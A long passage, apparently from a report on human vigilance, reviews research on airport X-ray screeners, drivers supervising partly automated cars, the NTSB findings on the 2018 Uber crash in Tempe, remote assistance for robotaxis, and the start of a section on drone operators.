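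The screeners who kept up their detection for more than 20 minutes got tests and feedback from the software several times a session. Without the planted threats, their attention might have faded sooner, but the researchers would have had no way to measure the decline.

Experiments provide good evidence that planted targets can improve detection, though within narrow limits. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed 50 extra displays, each containing a T, into 250 ordinary ones, and told the students after each extra display where the T had been. With these additions, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very low.

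A second experiment had 160 students look for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain why. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but they didn't inspect more items before giving up. An airport that mostly plants pistols may therefore do little to help its screeners find an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

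How much the added targets raise prevalence also matters. Becker and colleagues' extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Threat image projection raises it from almost nothing to a few percent, where the prevalence effect is still strong. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. Only one improved detection of rare targets: bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms. In the breast-screening comparison, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people examine each image.

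Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggests that planted targets helped by making targets seem more common, and feedback alone did not explain the benefit. This is a simpler explanation than the one an underload theorist might give, that planted targets break up a routine. People can respond to how often targets appear whether they are bored, exhausted or neither.

Threat image projection has more direct support as a way to measure screeners' performance. Buser analyzed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years, together with 1,194 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the same airport. Screeners who caught more planted threats also caught more of the real items. Buser recommends at least 100 planted threats per screener for a rough rating.

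The planted threats were easier to catch, however, so an airport that relied on them would overestimate its security. Screeners caught 79.5% of the items in the covert tests. Buser cites a finding that about a third of planted images look unrealistic, which lets screeners notice that the image is fake without recognizing the weapon. Detection of planted threats rose over the four years, and Buser advises replacing some of the images every year so that screeners don't memorize them.

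The records also don't include how many harmless bags a screener wrongly suspected, only which planted threats the screener missed. The 2023 field study used the share of all bags sent for a hand search as a substitute, but some of those bags did contain a knife or a bottle of water. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't establish whether the decline under heavy workload came from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. An airport could respond to a stricter criterion by planting more threats, but lower sensitivity would call for clearer images or a slower belt.

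### Searching and watching

Some psychologists doubt that X-ray screening is a vigilance task. Speed and colleagues point out that signals in the classic experiments last a second and a half at most, so a person whose attention slips for a moment misses the signal for good. A screener can stop the belt, or run it backward, and look again. Wolfe similarly notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that the images stay on the screen until the expert moves on. Screeners also have to decide about every bag, whereas someone watching a radar display can do nothing for an hour without anybody noticing.

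The steady detection in these studies is weak evidence about whether the robot operator could stay vigilant for an hour, because the operator, unlike a screener, can't go back for a second look. The decline under heavy workload is more worrying, because it appeared even though screeners can recover from a lapse.

The contrast between the jobs is only partial. The screeners in the field study had at most 20 seconds per bag and usually took less than four, and a person can look straight at a weapon without recognizing it. The wider evidence on inspection work is mixed. Speed and colleagues list studies in which performance fell within minutes, others in which it fell slowly, and several in which it didn't fall at all. They also mention an older observation that inspectors in the field often inspect for only five to 15 minutes at a stretch, because other parts of the job interrupt them. These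 interruptions may have unintentionally prevented the decrement in some workplaces.

A designer can make a watching job more like a searching job by having the machine wait. If each robot stayed at the curb until the operator cleared the crossing, a moment's inattention would delay a delivery instead of causing an accident. The operator would then face the same problem as an airport screener, because after several thousand safe crossings, "clear" is the obvious answer. People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time already work this way.

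## Supervising a partly automated car

The driver of a partly automated car traveling at 60 miles per hour has to notice a problem while the car is moving and may have only a second or two to act, whereas a delivery robot can wait at the curb until somebody approves the crossing.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and take over when the car makes a mistake. Tesla's Autopilot works this way. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites a forecast that Level 2 systems would reach 60% of the American market by 2025. An evidence review for the UK Department for Transport (Cretch, Spray and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers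 had a limited understanding of their own responsibilities and of what the systems can do.

A partly automated car sometimes prompts the driver to take over, but it gives no warning of a hazard it fails to detect. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, call this a silent failure. The car keeps driving toward the pedestrian or parked van, and the driver has much the same task as Mackworth's radar operators but far less time to do it.

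### Forty minutes of stopped cars

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, the drivers noticed fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did notice. They rated the task as demanding and stressful. So the vigilance decrement appears in automated driving too, but the experiment couldn't show why.

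In 2019 the same three researchers tried to find the cause by making the monitoring task harder for some drivers than for others. Sixty licensed drivers, most of them students of about 20, sat in a simulator while the car held its lane on a straight, foggy road at 60 miles per hour. They didn't have to steer or use the pedals. Most of the other cars at intersections had stopped at a safe distance, but 5.33% stuck out 15 inches into the driver's lane, and the automation couldn't detect these. Each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second, and the driver had to press a button if it was dangerous.

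Half of the drivers passed 15 stopped cars a minute, and the other half passed 30. Within each half, some drivers knew which side the next car would be on, because the cars alternated between left and right. For the others, the side was random.

Drivers detected more of the dangerous cars at the slower rate, and also when they knew where to look. Detection fell after the first ten minutes and then leveled off. According to Rice University, where DeLucia works, accuracy dropped by 7% to 21%, and even in the first ten minutes, drivers with the easiest version of the task detected only about 88% of the dangerous cars.

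False alarms also became rarer, so the researchers checked whether the drivers had grown more reluctant to press the button. They had, because 10% of the stopped cars in the practice drive were dangerous, so they began the real drive expecting more danger than there was. But sensitivity also fell, which a change in expectations can't explain. Greenlee and colleagues concluded that overload was the root cause of the decline. They suggested rest breaks, systems that respond when a driver is overloaded, and limiting automation to conditions in which the monitoring is manageable.

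### A lower level or a faster decline

Their main evidence for overload is that drivers with the harder watch detected less. That could mean a harder watch wears people down faster, or only that it is harder. Suppose drivers on an easy watch catch 90% of hazards at the start and 82% at the end. If drivers on a hard watch go from 80% to 72%, they do worse throughout, but their detection rate falls no faster. Only a steeper fall, such as from 80% to 60%, would be distinctive evidence for depletion, because it would show that the extra demand had sped up the decline.

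Greenlee and colleagues found lower detection but not a reliably faster decline. Detection fell most among drivers who passed 30 cars a minute on unpredictable sides and least among those who passed 15 a minute on predictable sides, as a depletion theorist would expect. But the differences between the four groups' declines weren't statistically significant. Each group had only 15 drivers, and the researchers suggest that the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

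A simpler explanation for the lower level is that the task is harder when people don't know where the next car will appear. They have a third of a second to find it and judge its position, so they would miss more cars even when wide awake. A depletion theorist could answer that attention can start to run down within minutes, so depletion might already have lowered the average for the first ten minutes. A minute-by-minute record could settle this. If depletion is responsible, the groups should start out equal and then separate, whereas a difference in difficulty should show from the first few cars.

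The workload ratings were high in every group, as they were for the inspectors Grier and colleagues tested, but drivers who inspected twice as many cars didn't rate the work as more demanding. The researchers suspect that the questionnaire was too coarse or that drivers can't sense the difference. Either problem would make the ratings a poor guide to how fast a person's attention is running out.

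If extra demand lowers detection from the outset, a rested driver will do nearly as badly as a tired one, and the carmaker would need to make hazards easier to see. If extra demand instead makes attention fade faster, drivers on demanding roads need shorter periods of supervising the car.

### Whether 15 cars a minute is too little to do

Greenlee and colleagues reasoned that if underload were the problem, drivers with less to inspect would do worse. Those drivers did better, so the researchers rejected underload as the explanation. That conclusion follows only if the slower condition left drivers with too little to do.

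It probably didn't. At fifteen cars a minute, drivers had to make a new judgment every four seconds, about twice the rate at which the airport screeners in the 2023 field study examined bags. The rate is also close to the 20 parts a minute that Grier and colleagues used to show how demanding a watch can be. A dangerous car appeared every 75 seconds on average. By contrast, *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis in which a more advanced automated car on real roads needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is once every two and a half to four hours, so the drivers in the slower condition had to act at least 120 times as often.

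The same review describes the relation between load and performance as an upside-down U, in which people do badly with too little to do, better with a moderate amount, and badly again with too much. If both of Greenlee's conditions lie on the overloaded side of the curve, performance will fall as demand rises, even if underload is also harmful. The 2019 experiment is good evidence that drivers can have too much to inspect, but it provides little evidence about how they perform on a quiet highway at night.

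Saxby and colleagues simulated conditions closer to a quiet highway. The students in their automated car had no stopped cars to judge and watched two red diamonds at the top of the screen. One of the diamonds would turn into an arrow if the automation failed, but the automation never failed. When the van later pulled out, these students braked 0.16 seconds later than students who had driven normally, enough time for a car at 60 miles per hour to travel another 14 feet. The difference in steering was larger. The monitoring students took 1.02 seconds to begin to swerve, compared with 0.65 seconds for those who had steered against gusts of wind.

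The monitoring students were still slow when the van pulled out, about two and a half minutes after they had taken back the wheel. Before that, they had kept to their lane more steadily than the students from the windy drive, so a carmaker that judged alertness by lane keeping would have wrongly picked them as the safer drivers. They reported trying about as hard to concentrate as the normal drivers did, so they had not simply given up.

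Having too little to do can thus leave a driver slow to react, though this test came after the watch and Greenlee's took place during it. Simulated drivers did badly both when they had hundreds of cars to judge, which they found hard, and when they had none, which they found easy. Real supervision doesn't clearly resemble either condition. Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between manual and partly automated driving. Results varied across the studies, with workload lower under automation in some, higher in others, and unchanged in others still. A designer therefore can't assume that the typical driver is either overloaded or underloaded.

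*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes a cleaner comparison, published by Greenlee's group in 2022, that kept the hazards the same and changed only who did the driving. People looked for dangerously stopped cars while they either drove the simulated car themselves or supervised it. Those who supervised became worse over time at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, while those who drove showed no change.

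This is hard to explain by simple depletion, because people who steer and look for hazards have more to do than people who only look for hazards, so they should tire sooner. A depletion theorist could say that steering draws on different abilities from judging parked cars, or that engagement maintains the supply of attention. The experiment also complicates the account of the criterion, because the supervising drivers raised more false alarms over time, whereas those in the 2019 experiment had raised fewer.

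### Eight questions in 45 minutes

If steering keeps drivers attentive, another task might do so without giving up the automation. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, cite a study in which truck drivers in a simulator drove better when they had a short voice exchange every 15 minutes, and another in which a word-association game helped people on a long, dull drive. As evidence against added tasks, they cite Helton and Russell's memory experiments and findings that phone use makes drivers worse at detecting hazards. They note that the helpful tasks were mostly brief, occasional and separate from the monitoring, while the harmful ones tended to run continuously during it.

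They then tested two kinds of brief task. Their 117 participants watched a 45-minute video from the front of a simulated automated car. An oncoming car passed every two seconds, 1,350 in all, and participants had to press the space bar whenever one crossed the center line, which happened 68 times. One group did nothing else. A second group also heard eight recorded general-knowledge questions at unpredictable moments and answered yes or no aloud. One question was whether January is the first month of the year. A third group heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the current speed limit was 55 miles per hour. Answering these meant looking for something on the right-hand side of the road.

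The design tests the two accounts' opposing predictions about extra tasks. The depletion account predicts that questions about the road will do the most harm because they also require the driver's eyes, while the underload account predicts that they will help most because they involve the driver in the drive.

| | Depletion account predicts | Underload account predicts | Hazards detected |
|---|---|---|---|
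| No questions | – | – | 94.5% |
| General-knowledge questions | Worse than no questions | Better than no questions | 98.0% |
| Questions about the road | Worst | Best | 94.5% |

Neither set of predictions came true. The general-knowledge questions helped people detect hazards, and the road questions made no difference. Everyone detected most of the 68 hazards, but people with general-knowledge questions missed fewer than half as many as people without questions, an average of 1.4 compared with 3.7.

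The general-knowledge questions also changed how detection declined over the drive, which the demands in Greenlee's experiment had not reliably done. Detection in the group asked these questions fell between the first and second quarters of the drive and then held steady, while in the other two groups it kept falling into the third quarter. Reaction times increased from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds over the drive, and the questions did not significantly affect this increase.

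### Why Mishler and Chen infer two causes

Mishler and Chen argue that depletion alone can't explain why an extra task improved detection, and that underload alone can't explain why the road questions didn't help. They propose that both kinds of question made people more alert, but that the road questions also required vision, which people needed to monitor the road, and this canceled out the benefit. Their explanation relies on Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, in which two tasks interfere most when they need the same resource, such as sight. A spoken question about January needs only hearing and speech, so the driver can keep watching the road.

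The signal detection measures provide further support. Sensitivity fell during the drive, which researchers often take as a sign of depletion, and the criterion became stricter, which is often taken as a sign of disengagement. On questionnaires, participants reported more distress and less engagement after the drive than before it.

The questions may plausibly have competed for drivers' vision, but this explanation doesn't require depletion. The hazards came from the oncoming lane and the answers were on the right-hand side of the road, so anyone checking a speed limit sign was looking away from that lane. That would hinder a rested driver as much as a tired one. Mishler and Chen never asked a question during a hazard, which limits this interference. But people who expected more questions about the road may have kept glancing at the roadside between questions, and eye tracking could show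 whether they did.

The two sets of questions also differed in difficulty. Drivers can name the first month of the year from memory, but they have to search for the speed limit. To isolate the effect of vision, an experimenter would need to use easy and hard questions of both kinds, or ask one group general-knowledge questions aloud and show another group the same questions on a screen.

The signal detection results are weaker evidence for two causes than they look. Mishler and Chen measured sensitivity with a statistic called A′, which is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. With H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the usual formula is

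A′ = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)].

In the first quarter of the drive, participants caught 98.7% of the hazards and had a false alarm rate of 2.7%, which gives an A′ of 0.990. Suppose that by the last quarter they judged the cars they noticed just as well but failed to notice one car in 20. Detection would fall to 93.8%, false alarms to 2.5% and A′ to 0.977. Mishler and Chen report 93.8%, 2.1% and 0.978 for that quarter. Such lapses would also make the criterion look stricter, so they could produce both of the changes that Mishler and Chen attribute to separate causes. The researchers also warn that false alarms were too rare for these measures to be fully reliable.

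Lapses are compatible with either account, since a person may lapse from tiredness or from boredom. The success of the general-knowledge questions is also ambiguous. Mishler and Chen suggest that a question may interrupt daydreams and give the driver a short break from monitoring. If the question works as a break, its success no longer counts against depletion, because depletion theory predicts that rest will help.

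This uncertainty matters less to a carmaker than to a psychologist. An occasional spoken question that doesn't require the driver to look away from the road seems to help people who are already watching it. But the evidence is a single experiment that used a video and a space bar, included only one kind of hazard, and never required anyone to take the wheel.

### Four cars on real roads

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues studied drivers on real roads rather than in a simulator. Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, with the Level 2 system on and off. They did a detection task during each drive, and the researchers compared their response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined over time, and it declined more with the automation on.

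The decline also occurs in real cars, where a mistake can injure someone, so it isn't just a product of harmless simulations. The same measure declined less when people drove manually, so time behind the wheel can't be the whole explanation. This result agrees with the 2022 simulator experiment, in which people got worse only when they supervised.

In the standard version of this task, the person responds to a light, sound or vibration that comes every three to five seconds. The signals weren't automation failures because nobody could safely stage those on a public road. Slower responses show that a driver has become less ready to react, but they don't measure how many hazards, such as swerving trucks, the driver would have missed.

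The task also cannot easily distinguish overload from underload. Researchers commonly use it to measure workload, reasoning that people respond slowly when they have little attention to spare. By that reasoning, slower responses under automation would mean that supervision is demanding. But Vasta and Biondi mention an earlier study in which Biondi's group interpreted poorer performance under automation as a sign of low workload. If slower responses can indicate either high or low workload, they confirm the decrement but don't show what caused it.

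Response times also differed between cars and were slowest in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences to the design of each car's interface. If they are right, a carmaker can affect the driver's alertness through the displays and controls, without changing how the car drives. However, the comparison covers only four models, which differ in many other ways.

### Looking somewhere else

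Simulator experiments on vigilance usually require people to watch as instructed. Greenlee and colleagues, for instance, took away their participants' phones, but ordinary drivers keep theirs. In the studies that Vasta and Biondi pooled, people were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things when partial automation was on. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, reached a similar conclusion from observations of everyday driving.

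Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite a study in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% with automation on. A driver who looks at the road 64% of the time would miss more than a third of hazards as brief as those in Greenlee's experiment, even with perfect attention whenever they looked. Most real hazards stay in view for longer than a third of a second, so the actual loss should be smaller. Still, drivers in a laboratory without phones probably detect more hazards than a carmaker's customers would.

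Where the drivers look instead offers a clue about the cause. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator past billboards showing well-known brand logos, for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation. The drivers then took a surprise memory test. They had looked at more billboards and recognized more logos from the automated drive than from the manual one. They looked at fewer billboards toward the end of the automated drive, but remembered them just as well.

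These drivers seem to have had attention to spare and used it on advertisements. This fits the underload account better, because people who were short of attention should have remembered less. The evidence is modest, since ten minutes may be too short for anyone to become depleted. A driver who isn't steering also has more time to look around, regardless of what happens to attention later.

### Prompts, displays and reminders

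The most useful recent test of a countermeasure seems at first to contradict Mishler and Chen. *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (Shipman, 2025) reports that Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of North Carolina State University also asked drivers questions. Their 24 participants each completed six simulated drives and had to take over the car at some point in every one. On some drives the car asked about the road, for example whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance. On others it asked about everyday matters, such as whether the driver had eaten breakfast. Both kinds of question helped drivers take over, but the road questions helped more.

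The results probably differ because people were looking in different places beforehand. Mishler and Chen's participants had nothing to do but watch the traffic, so a question about a road sign took their eyes off the hazards. Bai and Feng let their drivers do other things during the drive, and a question about the car behind gives someone glancing at a phone a reason to look up. Taking over also requires more knowledge of the surroundings than pressing a space bar does. A visual question may therefore hurt an attentive driver and help a distracted one, so a carmaker would have to know whether the driver is attentive before choosing what to ask. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze could detect this.

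The questions made almost no difference in a second experiment, in which Bai and Feng offered 24 other drivers money for solving anagrams on their phones. Performance also got worse overall. Feng explains both experiments by workload. Drivers with too little to do get bored, so even a question about breakfast helps, but drivers busy with anagrams have no capacity left. This explanation follows the same upside-down U as before. However, the payment could also explain the second result, because it gave drivers a good reason to look at their phones and ignore the car.

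Wang and colleagues tried to make failures more visible instead. In their simulator, a display projected onto the driver's view of the road drew boxes around the people and vehicles the car had detected, showed the car's planned path, or did both. In a silent failure, the pedestrian ahead would have no box, or the planned path would run through someone. The study tested 48 experienced drivers, by day and by night, with hazards in plain view and hazards hidden behind objects such as parked cars.

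The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the planned path increased their trust most. The researchers' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. Both accounts imply that clearer signals help, so such displays are one of the safer investments for a carmaker. But a missing box is an unusual signal, because the driver has to notice an absence. Wang and colleagues compared displays, not early and late parts of a long drive, so nobody yet knows whether drivers still notice a missing box after an hour in which every pedestrian had one. The added trust could also make drivers less inclined to check.

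Drivers may behave differently after weeks of practice than in a single session. Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation through a month with Tesla's Autopilot. The car issues reminders when a driver seems inattentive. If the driver doesn't respond, it escalates until it slows down and locks the driver out of the system. The reminders were meant to keep drivers' attention on the road, but over the month drivers also learned from them how long they could do something else without losing Autopilot. A question about the car behind is harder to answer out of habit, but Bai and Feng's drivers had only six drives in which to learn a way around it.

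## The safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash and the redesign of the job

A company that tests autonomous cars on public roads usually pays a safety driver to sit behind the wheel and take over when the software makes a mistake. Unlike the car owners who learned how long they could ignore Autopilot's reminders, safety drivers have weeks of training, and their employer can fire them for using a phone. One of them was at the wheel in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

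The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's data and a video of the operator. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), therefore shows what the system detected and where the operator was looking at the same moment.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
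| 6 | Drives at about 44 miles per hour | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane | Still looking down |
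| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

For more than four seconds after first detecting Herzberg, the system did not identify a collision risk. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was about to enter the car's path.

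Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. No alert sounded during the delay, and Uber relied on the operator to brake. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its braking system would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

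With the other protections gone, Herzberg's safety depended on one person noticing a silent failure. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin to respond. Four nights later, a police officer driving slowly down the same street could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

### A familiar loop and a television show

The operator had been on public roads for 39 minutes and was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile loop. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Her job was to watch the road and the system, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

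The safety driver looked down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 miles per hour to travel a third of a mile. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input during the last 19 minutes.

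She could still respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, while the show was streaming, the car alerted her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At the crash site, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

Uber filmed its operators, but nobody watched the video live. Managers checked recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a violation. In the 11 months to February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Unlike an airport's planted threats, the award did not measure detection.

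Uber also required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving, more than 13 times as long as European screeners may normally look at X-ray images. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, describes shifts of eight to ten hours on repetitive loops with few breaks. It quotes an operator who said it was easy to get complacent after so long.

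### From two people to one, and back

When this operator began her training, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road and was ready to take over, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber combined the two jobs in September and October 2017. It said that a new tablet made recording simple enough for one person to do both jobs and that the change let it run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

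A depletion theorist would object that the remaining operator now had two tasks. An underload theorist could defend the change, since noting the car's odd behavior gives a bored operator something relevant to do. The NTSB took the first view, concluding that the change increased the demands on the operator. But on the night of the crash, she had almost nothing to do on the tablet. By working alone, she had mainly lost a colleague who might have seen Herzberg or objected to her watching the television show.

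Uber stopped testing after the crash and changed its operators' job before resuming in December 2018. The table groups the main changes by the theory of vigilance that would support them.

| Change after the crash | Recommended by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A second person takes notes and also watches the road | Both accounts | The driver has one task fewer, and company relieves the monotony |
| No more than four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two | Both accounts | A break allows recovery and interrupts the routine |
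| Volvo's collision warning and braking stay on | Both accounts | A clear warning is easy to detect and can draw back wandering attention |
| A top speed of 25 miles per hour instead of 45 | Depletion account | The driver has more time for each judgment |
| A camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds | Underload account | The chime interrupts a lapse but restores no attention |
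| The system also reports the lapse to a supervisor, and operators sign the phone rule separately | Neither account | These measures deter deliberate distraction |
| At least 30 hours of new training, with tests and yearly recertification | Neither account, for the most part | Training improves skills and knowledge, which a tired or bored driver may still fail to use |

Uber also adopted a fatigue policy. Before the crash, it had only sent supervisors a memo saying that tired operators could go home. Such policies are not unusual in the industry. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), for example, mentions a fatigue management program for the company's test operators.

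An underload theorist would dislike Uber's decision to restrict its tests to a one-mile loop. At 25 miles per hour, a lap takes less than two and a half minutes, so a driver could pass the same corner up to 50 times before the compulsory break. The chime would not help much if the driver watched the road while thinking about something else, because the camera can only detect where the driver is facing. It is better suited to catching people who look at their phones. It is also harder to exploit than Autopilot's reminders because a supervisor receives a report.

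The NTSB said that the second operator and the new camera begin to address Uber's poor oversight. This is a reasonable judgment about the design of the job, but it doesn't show whether operators now catch more failures.

### Fading attention or a choice to look away

Both accounts concern a decline in vigilance during a watch. But the Tempe operator took her phone out of her backpack before the drive started, and her show began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Monitoring the car could not yet have exhausted or bored her, so the simplest explanation is that she decided to watch television.

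An underload theorist might answer that the driver knew from 73 earlier trips how dull this one would be and brought something to relieve the boredom. That is plausible. Her longest look down and her last one came on the same stretch of road, one lap apart, which may mean that she had learned where little usually happened. But this answer extends the theory from the minutes of a single watch to months in a job, and brings it close to Kurzban's opportunity-cost theory. Depletion theory fits less well, because following a television show while watching the road takes more attention than watching the road alone.

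The NTSB ruled out fatigue, citing interviews, phone records and witness accounts. The driver also had seven hours available for sleep the night before. This is good evidence against sleepiness, but weak evidence about passive fatigue, which can also affect well-rested people.

The investigators called the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning that people pay too little attention to a system because it rarely fails. Like the prevalence effect, complacency depends on how often failures occur, and it need not grow during a watch. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on research about other people. The recordings show where the operator looked, but not whether she trusted the car or simply ignored the rules.

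The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak oversight among the contributing factors. The human-factors website Visual Expert calls this surprising, because the NTSB also accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automation. This is a strong objection to Uber's decision to depend on a single watcher, but a weaker defense of the operator. The limits of vigilance explain why someone looking at the road might miss a pedestrian, and she wasn't looking at the road. Still, Uber had caught 18 other operators with only occasional checks, so she was evidently not the only one tempted to look away.

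Uber's recordings could have helped separate these explanations. Operators looking away more often toward the end of a drive would suggest fading attention, while operators with phones looking away from the first minute would suggest that they chose to. Comparing quiet stretches with busy ones would help distinguish boredom from overload, and comparing solo operators with pairs would show how much a colleague helped.

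In Tempe, one person had to catch an error that produced no timely warning, and no one was checking whether that person was watching. A single crash can show that a safeguard failed and under what conditions, but not how often safety drivers succeed. Uber's fleet had driven this loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Uber also recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated driving between September 2016 and March 2018, in 33 of which another vehicle hit the test car. Neither the mileage nor the incident count shows how many collisions operators prevented. To calculate a detection rate, Uber would have needed to count the failures that operators caught and those they missed, including the ones that hurt nobody.

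### Who has to notice a robotaxi's mistake

A monitor who rides in a robotaxi has essentially the Tempe operator's job. Uber's rules after the crash required the person in the driver's seat to notice a failure and take over, with a colleague in the passenger seat as a second check. Companies want to eliminate this job because it adds a wage to every car. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August that Tesla seemed to have done away with it in Austin, 14 months after its service began there.

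Another option is for one person in an office to watch several cars continuously. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three cars, though they have since loosened the rule. If those operators had to spot failures by themselves, they had the same task as the Tempe operator, with a worse view and less time for each car.

American companies say that their remote staff don't work this way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. They respond to requests from cars, for example about a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject their advice. About 70 are on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

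Waymo and six other companies described these jobs to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe even if no one answers a request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Motional's letter describes a car that recognizes an unusual situation, stops safely and proposes a plan, which a remote agent can approve or change. According to Tesla's letter, its staff wait for requests from a car or a passenger and, as a last resort, may drive a stopped car at up to 10 miles per hour. The letter describes the Austin service as fully autonomous since June 2025 and lists no duties for anyone riding in the car.

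In all of these arrangements, the car has to detect when it needs help. This makes the human job much easier, because people respond well to a clear signal, as the Tempe operator did when her car alerted her. But if the car fails without signaling a problem, no remote employee is watching for the mistake. Uber's software registered no emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a car with the same fault would not have requested help before then. An answer to a request made at that point would have come too late. Waymo says its remote advice takes a matter of seconds and isn't meant for avoiding collisions.

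Companies that remove the watcher therefore have to show that the car is safe enough without one. In its letter, Waymo reports that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This figure is far more informative than a promise that somebody is paying attention. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. A person who approves a bad plan can still contribute to a crash, especially if the car's own checks miss the same problem.

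Remote staff may also become tired or bored. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's staff spend about seven and a half hours at their desks, with two 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch. Aurora restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the workspace. The device restriction removes the temptation that the Tempe operator gave in to, but an underload theorist would worry about people sitting for hours in a quiet room with nothing to do between requests.

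Whether remote staff sit idle depends on how often the cars send requests, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Waymo has about 43 cars for each person on duty, so if every car sent one request an hour, each person would receive about 43 an hour, and a depletion theorist would want more staff. With one request per car per day, that would fall to fewer than two an hour, and an underload theorist would want to give staff something else to do.

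## One operator supervising several drones

Like a robotaxi's remote assistant, who waits for a car to request help, a military drone operator spends much of a shift waiting, but the drone operator has to notice unprompted when something in the drone's pictures matters. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* describes shifts of up to 12 hours on the Predator, an armed US Air Force surveillance drone. Automated systems keep the aircraft flying while the operator may watch a single house to see whether anyone enters or leaves.

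A team traditionally operates each aircraft. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, describes the military's hope that one person could instead supervise several vehicles. Software would plan the routes, pick out possible targets and recommend what to do. The operator would check an image now and then and confirm or reject the recommendation.

### Two hours with four drones

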